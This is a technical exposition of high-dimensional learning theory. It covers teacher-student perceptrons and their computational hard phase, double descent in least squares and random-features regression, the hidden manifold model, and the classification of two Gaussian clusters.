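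The best λ for both losses goes to zero as α grows. Aubin and colleagues found that the error no longer decays as 1/α when λ is fixed, probably because a fixed penalty keeps the weight vector ŵ from growing as it should. With more data, some examples lie closer to the boundary, and the max-margin student's ŵ must lengthen to give them all a weighted sum of at least 1 on the correct side. Its length per dimension, √q, grows almost exactly like α.

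The remaining gap comes from the loss function, and a different loss can close it. Aubin and colleagues construct a loss whose proximal operator reproduces the corresponding step of Bayes-optimal message passing, and prove that minimising it gives the optimal error. For a Gaussian teacher with ρ = 1, the matching penalty is the ordinary ℓ2 penalty with λ = 1. The loss is infinite on any misclassified training example, because a noiseless teacher's weights classify every training example correctly. Its shape depends on α and on the distribution of the teacher's weights, which a practitioner would not know.

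The results above assume that the student has the same form as the teacher. Aubin and colleagues also tried a "rectangle door" teacher, which gives the label +1 when the absolute value of its weighted sum exceeds 0.6745 and −1 otherwise, so that both labels are equally common. Reversing the sign of the input leaves this label unchanged but flips the prediction of a linear student. Logistic regression therefore stays at 50% error for any amount of data and any λ. The Bayes-optimal error is also 50% up to α ≈ 1.393, and then falls towards zero.

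### Comparison with worst-case bounds

The VC and Rademacher bounds fall only like 1/√α, more slowly than the max-margin error. They limit the difference between test and training error for all weight vectors at once, and Aubin and colleagues cite a replica calculation showing that, in this same task, the difference does shrink only like 1/√α for some weight vectors. The bounds therefore have the right rate for the set of all weight vectors, but they are too loose for the particular vectors that training finds.

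In this problem, a bound that uses the margin is worse than one that does not, even for a max-margin classifier. It limits the error to about 4√(q/α). Since q grows like α², the limit grows like 4√α, because the margin shrinks too fast for the extra examples to make up for it. At α = 100 the limit is 40, which is uninformative because an error probability cannot exceed 1.

This comparison somewhat understates the classical theory, because VC theory also has a sharper bound, of order (log α)/α, for classifiers that make no training errors. Up to the logarithm, this is the rate of the max-margin classifier. The bound also implies that the weight vectors with the slow 1/√α rate must make training errors. With its usual constants, however, it gives about 18% at α = 100, more than thirty times the actual error of 0.5%.

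It remains unclear which losses decay like 1/α and which like 1/√α. Aubin and colleagues knew of no general criterion.

### A teacher with weights of ±1

Now let every weight of the teacher be +1 or −1. With an ℓ2 penalty, none of the training errors above change, because they depend only on the teacher's length. The Bayes-optimal error does change, since the optimal student knows that only 2ᵈ teachers are possible. In the equations, the only difference is that q = r/(1 + r) becomes

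q = E[tanh(r + √r·ξ)],

the overlap one gets by estimating a ±1 weight, instead of a Gaussian one, from a reading of quality r.

The optimal error now falls smoothly to about 19% and then jumps to zero. Zdeborová puts the jump at α = 1.245 and Barbier and colleagues put it at 1.249. Solving the equations to three decimals supports 1.245.

Counting candidate teachers explains the jump. Below the threshold, the number of ±1 vectors that agree with every training label grows like e^(sd) with s > 0, so the true teacher has almost no weight in the posterior. Nearly all of these vectors have the same overlap with the teacher, about 0.7 when α is close to the threshold. Each additional example rules out some of the wrong vectors and lowers s. At α = 1.245, s reaches zero, and beyond it only the teacher is left. The error jumps instead of falling gradually because there are no candidates with overlaps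 of 0.8 or 0.9.

The equations have two coexisting solutions, one with q well below 1, which corresponds to the wrong vectors, and one with q = 1, which corresponds to the teacher. Both are local maxima of the free entropy, and the higher one gives the Bayes-optimal error. The two maxima are equally high at the threshold, where the switch from one to the other is a first-order transition, like the freezing of water.

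A student cannot do much better than this with fewer examples. Each label carries at most one bit and the teacher consists of d bits, so no method can identify the teacher below α = 1. Barbier and colleagues found that a door-shaped teacher with ±1 weights and equally common labels reaches this limit exactly, with the optimal error dropping from 50% directly to zero at α = 1.

### The hard region

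To exploit the jump, a student has to find the teacher among 2ᵈ vectors, and trying them all is infeasible for d = 1,000. The best known efficient method is again message passing. In its state evolution, q starts near 0, increases from round to round, and stops at the first solution it reaches. Message passing therefore ends at the solution with the lower overlap as long as that solution exists, even if the solution at q = 1 has a higher free entropy. The lower solution disappears at α ≈ 1.493. The algorithm's error is about 10% just below that point and zero above it.

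Between α = 1.245 and 1.493, the data determine the teacher but message passing doesn't find it. Zdeborová compares this region to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point although ice is more stable. Barbier and colleagues call such an interval a hard phase and tend to think that no efficient algorithm does better than message passing there. Earlier authors had calculated the value 1.493 without giving it any algorithmic meaning. Others had argued that misleading states persist up to at least α ≈ 1.628 and had speculated that random-sampling methods would fail until then.

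Training with a convex loss does not produce the transition to zero error. At α = 2, well above both thresholds, tuned logistic regression still has an error of about 17.5% when the teacher's weights are ±1, because an ℓ2 penalty does not use that fact. Message passing does use it and has zero error at the same α.

The jump depends on the distribution of the teacher's weights. When many weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian, Barbier and colleagues found a smooth curve, which message passing reaches at every α and logistic regression nearly reaches. The door-shaped teacher with ±1 weights has a wider hard region, from α = 1 to about 1.566. Barbier and colleagues also trained a neural network with two hidden layers on the door-shaped teacher. It learned the rule only approximately and used many more examples and training steps than message passing.

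### Three classes

With k classes, the teacher has k weight vectors, and the label is the class whose weighted sum is largest. Only differences between the sums matter, so matrices of size (k − 1) × (k − 1) replace the single overlaps.

*Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* extends this analysis to k = 3 and finds similar results. For ±1 weights, the optimal error jumps to zero at α ≈ 2.45, and message passing succeeds from α ≈ 2.89. Both values are slightly less than twice those for two classes, as expected with two independent vectors to find instead of one. For Gaussian weights, the cross-entropy loss (the multi-class version of the logistic loss) comes very close to the optimum once λ is tuned, while the square loss stays visibly above it. With λ fixed at 1, the errors fall like 1/√α. The paper leaves open whether tuning λ restores the 1/α decay for more than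 two classes.

### Later work on the hard region

It is easier to show that a problem is solvable in principle than to show that it is computationally hard. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey of the gaps between what is possible in principle and what efficient algorithms can do, notes that analysing a brute-force method is enough to show that a problem is solvable, while the failure of known algorithms may only mean that nobody has found the right one. Since no one currently knows how to prove that every efficient algorithm fails, researchers look for obstacles that make large classes of them fail.

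One such obstacle is the overlap gap property. It holds if every large enough group of solutions contains two that are either very similar or very different, so that their overlap falls outside an intermediate range. When it holds, stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change a little, provably fail. Message passing is one of these algorithms. The property doesn't prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm. Certain systems of linear equations over bits (XOR-SAT) have solutions that are just as disconnected, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly.

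*Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) studies ±1 teachers whose label flips each time the weighted sum moves by a distance δ. As δ shrinks, the overlap gap appears at ever smaller α, and the amount of data that message passing needs grows without limit. The gap between 1.245 and 1.493 is therefore a mild case, and the paper suggests using the extreme ones in cryptography. It describes such gaps as still present in the teacher-student setting and reports no efficient algorithm that closes the gap for the sign function.

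The newest hardness results concern the storage problem, where labels are random. *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025) reports that a gap is widely believed to exist there too, because the best algorithms stop short of the capacity. Physicists expect almost all ±1 solutions of this problem to be isolated, meaning that a finite fraction of the weights must change to reach any other solution. Efficient algorithms nevertheless find solutions when α is small. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, proved that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. A stable algorithm that almost always finds some solution almost never finds an isolated one, so it must be finding rare clusters of solutions instead. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) studies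 the same question for algorithms that build their answer step by step as the data arrive.

These theorems do not carry over directly to a problem with a teacher. Above α = 1.245 the teacher is an isolated solution, and above 1.493 message passing finds it, even though message passing is stable. It can because a teacher's labels, unlike random ones, contain information about where the solution lies. Neither theorem establishes whether an efficient algorithm can use that information between 1.245 and 1.493.

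## Least squares and random features with a linear teacher

With a vanishing penalty, ridge regression on a perceptron's labels did worst at α = 1, where the student has one example per weight. If the teacher is linear, the error has a short formula that can be worked out by hand and already shows double descent.

### Least squares in closed form

The teacher's label y is now a real number, w*·x/√d plus noise of variance Δ. The inputs are unchanged. The student predicts ŵ·x/√d and trains on the square loss with λ → 0. Its excess error R is the mean squared difference between its prediction and the teacher's noiseless output on a fresh input, which equals ρ − 2m + q. A student that always predicts zero has R = ρ.

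The three perceptron equations for m, q and V still hold, because only the label has changed. With c = V/(1 + V), they become

- αc(ρ − m) = λVm
- αc²(R + Δ) = q − m²/ρ
- αc = 1 − λV

Suppose first that there are more examples than weights. As λ → 0, the third equation gives c = 1/α and the first gives m = ρ. The right-hand side of the second is then R itself, so (R + Δ)/α = R. With fewer examples than weights, V diverges, c tends to 1 and λV tends to 1 − α. The first equation gives m = αρ, and the second gives R. The result is

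- R = Δ/(α − 1) for α > 1,
- R = ρ(1 − α) + Δα/(1 − α) for α < 1.

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derived the same formulas from random matrix theory. Their proof assumes only that the input coordinates are independent and that their distribution has slightly more than four finite moments, so the inputs need not be Gaussian. Their simulations with 200 examples fall on the predicted curves.

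Below α = 1, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label exactly. A vanishing penalty and gradient descent from zero weights both select the shortest one, the minimum-norm solution. This solution lies in the subspace spanned by the n training inputs. That subspace is randomly oriented and contains on average a fraction α of the teacher's squared length, so the student misses the remaining ρ(1 − α). The other term comes from label noise.

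The table gives the error for ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.25. The last column is for ridge regression with the best penalty.

| α | Missed directions | Label noise | Total, λ → 0 | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.640 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0.431 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Increasing α from 0.5 to 0.9 examples per weight triples the error of the unpenalised student. For these values of ρ and Δ, the error has a local minimum at α = 0.5, and between α = 0.75 and α = 1.25 the student does worse than one that always predicts zero.

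### Small eigenvalues and the peak

The noise term diverges because the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix C = XᵀX/n approaches zero as α approaches 1. Here X is the n × d matrix of inputs, and each eigenvalue s of C is the variance of the training inputs along one direction. For fresh inputs this variance is 1 in every direction, but in a finite sample it is larger in some directions and smaller in others. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − 1/√α)² to (1 + 1/√α)² when α > 1. The smallest is about 0.086 at α = 2 and about 0.002 at α = 1.1.

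The training inputs hardly vary along a direction with a tiny s, so they contain almost no information about the teacher's weight there. Least squares still fits the labels, including their noise, which requires a large weight. The expected squared error of that weight is Δ/(αs), or about 105 in the worst direction at α = 1.1. Fresh inputs vary by the usual amount along this direction, so the error in the weight causes errors in the predictions. Averaging Δ/(αs) over all directions gives Δ/(α − 1).

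Below α = 1, d − n eigenvalues are exactly zero, but they do not amplify noise because the minimum-norm solution has no component along their eigenvectors. The other n eigenvalues move away from zero as α falls, and the smallest is 0.17 at α = 0.5. The worst case is therefore α = 1, where the eigenvalues are nonzero but come arbitrarily close to zero.

A ridge penalty shrinks the student's weight in each direction by the factor αs/(αs + λ). This reduces the noise but also some of the signal, and the expected squared error in that direction becomes

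(Δαs + ρλ²)/(αs + λ)².

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = Δ/ρ, the same ratio as for a perceptron's labels. Because s drops out, this one penalty is best in every direction. With this choice the error in each direction is Δ/(αs + Δ/ρ), which is never larger than ρ, and the peak disappears. The total is the positive solution of

R² + (Δ + (α − 1)ρ)R − ρΔ = 0,

and it falls steadily as α grows. In the example the best λ is 0.25.

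In practice nobody knows Δ and ρ, but Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same limiting error as the optimal penalty. This method predicts each training example from all the others and picks the λ with the smallest error.

### Why the linear model is not enough

Double descent usually refers to growing a model while the training set stays fixed. In the linear model, this means raising d with n fixed, which corresponds to reading the table from bottom to top. The error peaks and then falls, but for very large d it returns to ρ, the error of predicting zero. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, list three ways in which the linear model differs from what practitioners see. Its lowest error occurs with fewer parameters than examples. Changing the number of parameters requires changing the input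 dimension. Some positive penalty always gives lower error than a vanishing one, whereas large neural networks often do well without any penalty.

Hastie and colleagues changed the linear model in two ways to remove some of these differences. In one version the student uses only p of the relevant features, and the signal from the others acts as additional label noise. Adding features reduces this noise, so the minimum test error can lie beyond the interpolation threshold, the point at which the student can first fit its training data exactly. The error rises again as still more features are added.

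In the second version, the label depends on a small number of latent variables. The student sees only p features, each a noisy linear measurement of those variables. More features average out the measurement noise, and past the threshold the error keeps falling as p grows without bound. With 20 examples per latent variable and many features, the best penalty was zero even when the labels were noisy. Random features lead to almost the same model, and the measurement noise doesn't have to be built in.

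### The Gaussian substitute for random features

A random-features student is a two-layer network that trains only its output layer. It computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(fⱼ·x/√d), j = 1, …, p,

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, and the vectors fⱼ (the rows of a matrix F) are random and stay fixed. Only the p coefficients aⱼ are fitted. Rahimi and Recht proposed the method in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel regression, which it approaches as p grows. For the theory, its advantage is that p is independent of d. The limit now sends n, p and d to infinity together, with both ratios fixed.

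The features are nonlinear functions of shared inputs, so they depend on one another in complicated ways. The calculation becomes tractable once each feature is split into a linear part and a remainder. If fⱼ has length √d, then g = fⱼ·x/√d is a standard Gaussian variable, and

σ(g) = κ0 + κ1g + κ* × remainder,

with κ0 = E[σ(g)], κ1 = E[gσ(g)] and κ*² = E[σ(g)²] − κ0² − κ1². This choice of constants gives the remainder mean zero and variance one and makes it uncorrelated with g.

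Two different features have inputs g whose correlation is fⱼ·fₖ/d, typically of size 1/√d. The correlation between their remainders is at most about the square of this, or 1/d. Correlations of size 1/√d among p features change the eigenvalues of the feature covariance appreciably, while those of size 1/d leave nearly all of them unchanged. One can therefore replace the remainders by independent Gaussian noise ζⱼ:

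σ(fⱼ·x/√d) → κ0 + κ1 fⱼ·x/√d + κ*ζⱼ.

For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(g) = max(0, g), the mean is κ0 = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. E[gσ(g)] and E[σ(g)²] are both half of E[g²], or 1/2, because only positive g contribute, so κ1 = 1/2. Then κ*² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091 and κ* ≈ 0.301. The part of a ReLU feature that is linear in the input accounts for 73% of its variance, and the other 27% counts as noise. For σ = sign, κ1² = 2/π and κ*² = 1 − 2/π, the same split into signal and noise as in ridge regression on a perceptron's labels.

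The word "noise" is slightly misleading, since the remainder is a fixed function of x that a student who knew F could calculate. Replacing the remainder with noise is valid because a student that fits a linear combination of the features cannot use this dependence on x when p and n are only proportional to d.

Mei and Montanari proved that ridge regression has the same limiting error on the two sets of features when the teacher is linear. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, credits Hu and Lu with proving this for general convex losses, and lists later extensions to deep random features and self-attention layers. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that the equivalence can fail if n and p grow like d². Clustered inputs need a separate analysis.

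### Ridge regression on random features

With the substitute, the student performs linear regression on p noisy measurements of x. Mei and Montanari calculated its error for every p/d, n/d and λ. Their formula is long but reproduces the whole double-descent curve.

The error peaks at p = n, and as λ → 0 it diverges there even without label noise. In plain least squares, the noise term causes the peak, so both vanish when Δ = 0. With random features the peak remains because the p features act as noisy measurements of x and don't determine it exactly. Part of the teacher's output therefore can't be predicted from the features, and this part acts like label noise. In simulations with three noiseless examples per input dimension, ReLU features showed the predicted peak for several values of the input dimension.

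Beyond the peak, the unpenalised student's error falls strictly as p grows. The noise has less effect, as in the linear model, and a wider network also measures x more accurately. For a fixed λ, the error in the plotted cases is always lowest at very large p. Mei and Montanari also tracked the size of the fitted coefficients, which rises up to the threshold and then falls. Beyond the threshold, a wider network is therefore simpler by this measure, although it has more parameters. If λ is tuned separately for each width, the peak vanishes and the error decreases steadily with p.

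Whether a very wide network benefits from a penalty depends on the signal-to-noise ratio ρ/Δ. Above a critical value the best λ is zero, and below it a positive λ is better. The reason becomes visible when p is much larger than d. The inner product of the feature vectors of two examples x and x′, divided by p, is then close to κ0² + κ1² x·x′/d, with an extra κ*² when the two examples are the same one. These inner products form an n × n matrix, and adding a constant to its diagonal is exactly what a ridge penalty does. The very wide student therefore has the same error as ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty

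(κ*² + λ′)/κ1²,

where λ′ is the network's own penalty after rescaling. Even at λ′ = 0 there is a built-in penalty of κ*²/κ1², about 0.363 for ReLU. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation.

The best penalty on raw inputs is Δ/ρ, so if the built-in penalty already exceeds this value, adding more makes performance worse. The critical ratio in their theorem therefore simplifies to κ1²/κ*², or about 2.75 for ReLU, regardless of the number of examples.

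In the example with ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.25, the ratio is 4, so the best penalty for a very wide ReLU network is zero. Its errors at α = 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2 are 0.645, 0.438, 0.363 and 0.180. These are far below the errors of unpenalised least squares near α = 1 and slightly above those of tuned ridge regression on the raw inputs. Tuned ridge is Bayes-optimal when the teacher's weights and the noise are Gaussian, so no choice of width or activation could do better here. The widest networks are therefore best only among random-features students.

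### Other losses and other feature matrices

Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, used the replica method to extend the formula to any convex loss and to a wide range of feature matrices, including deterministic ones. The extended formula agreed closely with simulations at d = 200. For classification, they used labels sign(w*·x/√d) and the feature nonlinearity σ = sign, and compared the square and logistic losses at three examples per input dimension.

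Both losses produce a peak in test error when the penalty is small, but at different widths. For the square loss, the peak is at p = n, where n linear equations in p unknowns become solvable. For the logistic loss, it is at the width where a flat boundary in feature space can first separate the two classes, which allows the training loss to go to zero. If the input dimension is much larger than n, the labels are effectively random for the student and separation requires p = n/2, which matches the perceptron's capacity of two random examples per weight. With more examples per input dimension, the labels and features are more strongly correlated, so fewer features suffice. The logistic loss gave lower test error than the square loss except in a small region around its own peak, whether or not λ was tuned.

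The feature matrix affects the error only through the eigenvalues of FᵀF. When F has independent Gaussian entries, the eigenvalues are spread out, so the features measure some directions of the input poorly. If F is orthogonal, all non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Gerace and colleagues found that orthogonal features always gave a lower error than Gaussian ones and needed a smaller p to get close to the kernel limit. Simulations with Hadamard and cosine-transform matrices, which are deterministic and quick to multiply by, agreed with the same theoretical curve. The advantage of orthogonal features, which practitioners had already noticed, follows from the formula.

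### The hidden manifold model

The same equations have a second reading, in which the nonlinear features are the data. Real inputs occupy a small part of the space they live in: almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like a picture. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, cite estimates of about 14 dimensions for the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels, and about 35 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, which have 3,072 values each. Their hidden manifold model imitates this structure in three steps:

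- draw a latent vector c with d independent Gaussian coordinates;
- compute the observed input x = σ(Fc/√d), which has p coordinates, usually with p > d;
- let a teacher compute the label from c, not from x.

A one-layer generative network produces data this way, with c as its random input. The observed coordinates are correlated and non-Gaussian, and the label is not a simple function of them.

In random-features learning, the student expands its inputs to make the task easier, whereas here the expansion is part of the process that creates the data, and the student has to undo it. Goldt and colleagues showed that the weighted sums of student and teacher are still jointly Gaussian in the limit, so the usual overlaps determine the error. The result requires a balance condition, roughly that the student's weights don't align too closely with F. F need not be random and can come from a trained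 generator. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) generalises this setting so that teacher and student can use any two correlated sets of Gaussian features.

Gerace and colleagues calculated how well a linear classifier with the square loss and a tuned penalty learns such data. The latent dimension d matters most. When d is small compared with p, the error is low even with fewer examples than observed coordinates, as long as n is at least roughly d. If d is much larger than p, the classifier does badly because the observed coordinates carry little information about the label.

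Some error remains however many examples there are. It levels off at 3.25% when σ = erf, a smooth step function, and there are ten observed coordinates for each latent one. For erf, κ1 ≈ 0.651 and κ* ≈ 0.200, so the best linear combination of the observed coordinates captures about 99% of the variance of the teacher's weighted sum. The missing 1% tilts the student's boundary about 0.1 radians away from the teacher's, and dividing this angle by π gives the error. Gerace and colleagues leave open whether a student with hidden neurons could do better.

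### Comparison with trained networks

Random-features regression reproduces the main observations that gave double descent its name: test error peaks where training error reaches zero, falls again beyond that point, and is lowest in the largest models. It also accounts for the peak in tasks with clean labels and its disappearance under a well-chosen penalty. The problem is convex and has a single solution for each λ > 0, so none of these effects depends on the difficulties of optimising a deep network.

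The peak and the good performance of very large models often appear together, but Gerace and colleagues stress that they are independent. In the solved cases, plain least squares has the peak even though its largest models are no better than predicting zero, while random features with a tuned penalty perform best at the largest sizes and have no peak. Finding a peak in an experiment therefore doesn't establish that a larger model will be better than a small one, and finding no peak isn't evidence against large models.

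The connection is more direct for real networks in the lazy training regime, which Hastie and colleagues describe. Such a network has so many parameters that each one barely moves from its random starting value θ0. The network's output is then approximately linear in the change of its parameters, and the derivatives of the output at θ0 serve as the random features. Training amounts to minimum-norm least squares on these derivatives. To apply the formulas, one must also assume that Gaussian features with the same covariance give the same error. Hastie and colleagues proved this for random features whose activation has no linear part (κ0 = κ1 = 0), and they expect it to hold more widely, though not for every network and dataset.

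The theory does not cover networks outside the lazy regime, which change their features as they learn. This matters because fixed random features can learn very little in this limit. Mei and Montanari added a nonlinear component to the teacher and found that the student learns only the linear part, while the rest acts as noise during training and remains as error afterwards. They compared three targets: x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5, and the noiseless functions x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, whose nonlinear terms also have variance 0.5. With 300 examples in 100 dimensions, the three error curves nearly coincided, although two of the targets were exact functions of at most two coordinates.

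Increasing width alone does not help, because random features cannot learn even a quadratic function unless the number of features and the number of examples both grow about as fast as d². For isotropic inputs with 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, d² is about 615,000.

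## Telling two Gaussian clusters apart

Because the clusters of a Gaussian mixture overlap, some test error remains however many examples there are. The simplest case has two clusters with centres v and −v. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = yv + z,

where the d coordinates of z are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. The length ‖v‖ stays fixed as d grows. Someone who knows v predicts the sign of v·x. On a fresh example y(v·x)/‖v‖ is Gaussian with mean ‖v‖ and variance one, so for clusters of equal size this rule errs with probability Φ(−‖v‖), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For ‖v‖ = 1 the error is 15.9%.

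### Averaging the examples

A student has to estimate v from the training set. Multiplying each input by its label brings both clusters to the same place, since yᵢxᵢ = v + yᵢzᵢ, and one can then take the average:

ŵ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ = v + noise.

Each coordinate of the noise has variance 1/n. That is tiny, but there are d coordinates, so the squared length of the noise is d/n = 1/α. The noise has no preferred direction and is therefore almost perpendicular to v. It follows that ŵ·v tends to ‖v‖² and ‖ŵ‖² to ‖v‖² + 1/α. On a fresh example, y(ŵ·x) is Gaussian with mean ŵ·v and variance ‖ŵ‖², which gives

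generalisation error = Φ(−‖v‖²/√(‖v‖² + 1/α)).

With ‖v‖ = 1 and α = 2 this is Φ(−0.816), or 20.7%. For large α the excess over 15.9% shrinks like 0.121/α.

Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, showed that no method does better than this average for clusters of equal size. Because the noise is Gaussian, the probability of the training set under a candidate centre depends on the candidate only through its length and its inner product with Σ yᵢxᵢ. This sum therefore contains all the information in the examples about v. Averaging is not optimal for a perceptron teacher, because it ignores the fact that examples near the teacher's boundary are more informative than others. At α = 2, it gives an error of 23.1%, compared with an optimum of 17.5%.

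### The equations for a trained student

Since this simple rule is optimal, the question is how close ordinary training comes to it. Mignacco and colleagues trained a linear student with weighted sum zᵢ = w·xᵢ/√d + b. The bias b shifts the boundary away from the origin, and the ℓ2 penalty applies only to w. The relevant overlaps are q = ŵ·ŵ/d and m = ŵ·v/√d. For equal clusters, b is zero and the error is Φ(−m/√q).

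Using Gordon's inequality, they proved that the overlaps solve a closed set of equations. With P the same proximal operator as for the perceptron, the equations are

- α E[y(P − ω)] = m/‖v‖²
- α E[(P − ω)²] = q − m²/‖v‖²
- α E[1 − ∂P/∂ω] = 1 − λV
- E[P − ω] = 0, which fixes b.

The equations for the squares and for ∂P/∂ω are the same as for the perceptron, with ‖v‖² in place of ρ, but the joint distribution of y and ω is different. In a mixture, one draws the label y first and then draws ω from a Gaussian with mean ym + b and variance q. There is no teacher's sum u, so y replaces u in the first equation.

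For the square loss and equal clusters, the equations can be solved by hand:

m/√q = [‖v‖²/√(‖v‖² + 1/α)] · √(1 − a²/α), with a = 1 − λV.

The bracket is the value for plain averaging, and the square root accounts for how much worse training with the square loss does. The number a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the ridge penalty shrinks the student's weights, averaged over all directions of the input space. It goes to zero as λ grows. The table gives the resulting errors for ‖v‖ = 1.

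| α | Averaging (optimal) | Ridge, λ = 1 | Least squares, λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.2% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 25.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| 10 | 17.0% | 18.0% | 18.3% |

As the penalty goes to zero, a tends to α when α < 1 and to 1 when α > 1. The square root is then zero at α = 1, which produces the interpolation peak familiar from linear regression. Even at α = 2, well past the peak, unpenalised least squares has the same error as averaging does with a quarter of the examples.

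### Why the strongest penalty is best for equal clusters

In the formula for the square loss, a larger λ always lowers the error, and the error reaches the optimum as λ goes to infinity. Mignacco and colleagues found the same for the hinge and logistic losses at every α. This looks odd, because an infinite penalty forces the weights to zero. But the prediction depends only on the direction of ŵ, and the direction has a sensible limit. When the weights are small, all the sums zᵢ are close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line, ℓ(0) − c·yz with some slope c > 0. Training then minimises

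−c Σᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ/√d + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

and the minimiser is Σ yᵢxᵢ times a small constant. A strong penalty thus turns every such loss into the averaging rule. Mignacco (2022), in *Statistical physics insights on the dynamics and generalisation of artificial neural networks*, follows the approach to this limit. For ‖v‖ = 1 and large λ, m is close to α/λ and √q to √(α(α + 1))/λ, so λ cancels from their ratio.

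At a finite penalty the choice of loss does matter, and the ranking is the reverse of the one for a perceptron teacher, where ridge regression did worst. Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that for two equal clusters the square loss has the lowest error among smooth convex losses, both without a penalty and with a tuned one. For round clusters, the reason can be read off the equations. Write yω = m + √q·g with g a standard Gaussian variable, and let D = y(P − ω). The equations fix the average of D, its correlation with g, and its mean square. The mean square of any variable is at least the sum of the squares of the other two quantities, with equality only if D is a linear function of g. Inserting the three values gives

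m/√q ≤ [‖v‖²/√(‖v‖² + 1/α)] · √(1 − a²/α)

for every convex loss. The square loss attains the bound because its proximal operator is linear in ω.

Without a penalty, least squares beats logistic regression whenever the logistic solution exists, even though logistic regression is the maximum-likelihood method for this problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y = +1 given x is 1/(1 + e^(−2v·x)), which is exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The textbook argument for maximum likelihood requires many examples per weight, which the proportional limit rules out.

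### Clusters of different sizes

Suppose that 80% of the points belong to the cluster at v, with ‖v‖ = 1 and α = 2 as before. The plain average still misclassifies 20.7% of fresh points. A student that ignores the input and always names the larger cluster does better, with 20%. The remedy is to move the boundary towards the smaller cluster by adding the bias

b = (q/2m) · log(p₊/(1 − p₊)),

where p₊ is the share of the cluster at v. Here b is about 1.04 and the error drops to 14.1%, compared with 11.2% for someone who knows the centres. Mignacco and colleagues proved that averaging with this bias is again Bayes-optimal, and confirmed it in simulations with 5,000 dimensions.

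Training with a loss and a penalty no longer reaches the optimum. As λ goes to infinity the weights vanish, but the bias is not penalised and settles at a nonzero value whose sign favours the larger cluster, so the student assigns every point to that cluster. The best λ is therefore finite, and Mignacco and colleagues found that even at that λ the square and logistic losses give errors above the optimum at every α.

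Resetting the bias after training would not fully repair a strongly penalised student, because the direction of ŵ is also worse. With the square loss and a very large λ, ŵ is proportional to Σ(yᵢ − b)xᵢ, where b is the average label, 0.6 in the example. Examples from the larger cluster get weight 0.4 and those from the smaller one −1.6. This direction is only as good as a plain average over 4p₊(1 − p₊) = 64% of the examples. The plain average does better because it uses the fact that the centres lie opposite each other about the origin, which a student that fits its own bias does not use.

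An infinite penalty is therefore optimal only when the two clusters are exactly equally likely. Mignacco and colleagues computed the error for cluster shares of 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and closer still to one half. The range of λ with nearly optimal error grew wider, but it always ended in a plateau where the student assigns every point to the larger cluster. The plateau disappeared only at exactly one half. A finite training set almost never has equal numbers of the two labels, so simulations with equal probabilities also reached the plateau, even in 10,000 dimensions. In practice one needs a large but finite λ, which cross-validation can find.

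### When a flat boundary separates the training set

As with random features, the hinge and logistic losses have their interpolation peak at a different place from the square loss. Their error has a kink at α*, the largest α for which some flat boundary classifies every training example correctly. A stronger penalty smooths out this kink. Below α*, the classifier trained with either loss approaches the max-margin classifier as λ goes to zero, although extremely slowly for the logistic loss.

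Mignacco and colleagues derived a formula for α* that has a simple interpretation. Let r be the cosine of the angle between the student's weight vector and v. For equal clusters, an example's sum, measured towards its correct side, behaves like r‖v‖ + g, with g a standard Gaussian variable. If this is negative, the example falls short by S = max(0, −r‖v‖ − g). The student can correct shortfalls by adjusting the part of its weight vector that is perpendicular to v. It can remove all of them if nE[S²] is less than d(1 − r²), and therefore

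α* = maximum over r of (1 − r²)/E[S²].

A larger r makes shortfalls rarer but leaves less of the vector free for corrections. If the clusters coincide (‖v‖ = 0), the best choice is r = 0, and since E[S²] = 1/2, the threshold is the perceptron's capacity for random labels, α* = 2. The threshold rises to about 3.7 for ‖v‖ = 1, where the best r is about 0.61, and to about 21 for ‖v‖ = 2. Clusters with unequal numbers of points are easier to separate, because the boundary can move away from the larger one. Even when the clusters coincide, an 80–20 split of the labels raises the threshold from 2 to about 2.7.

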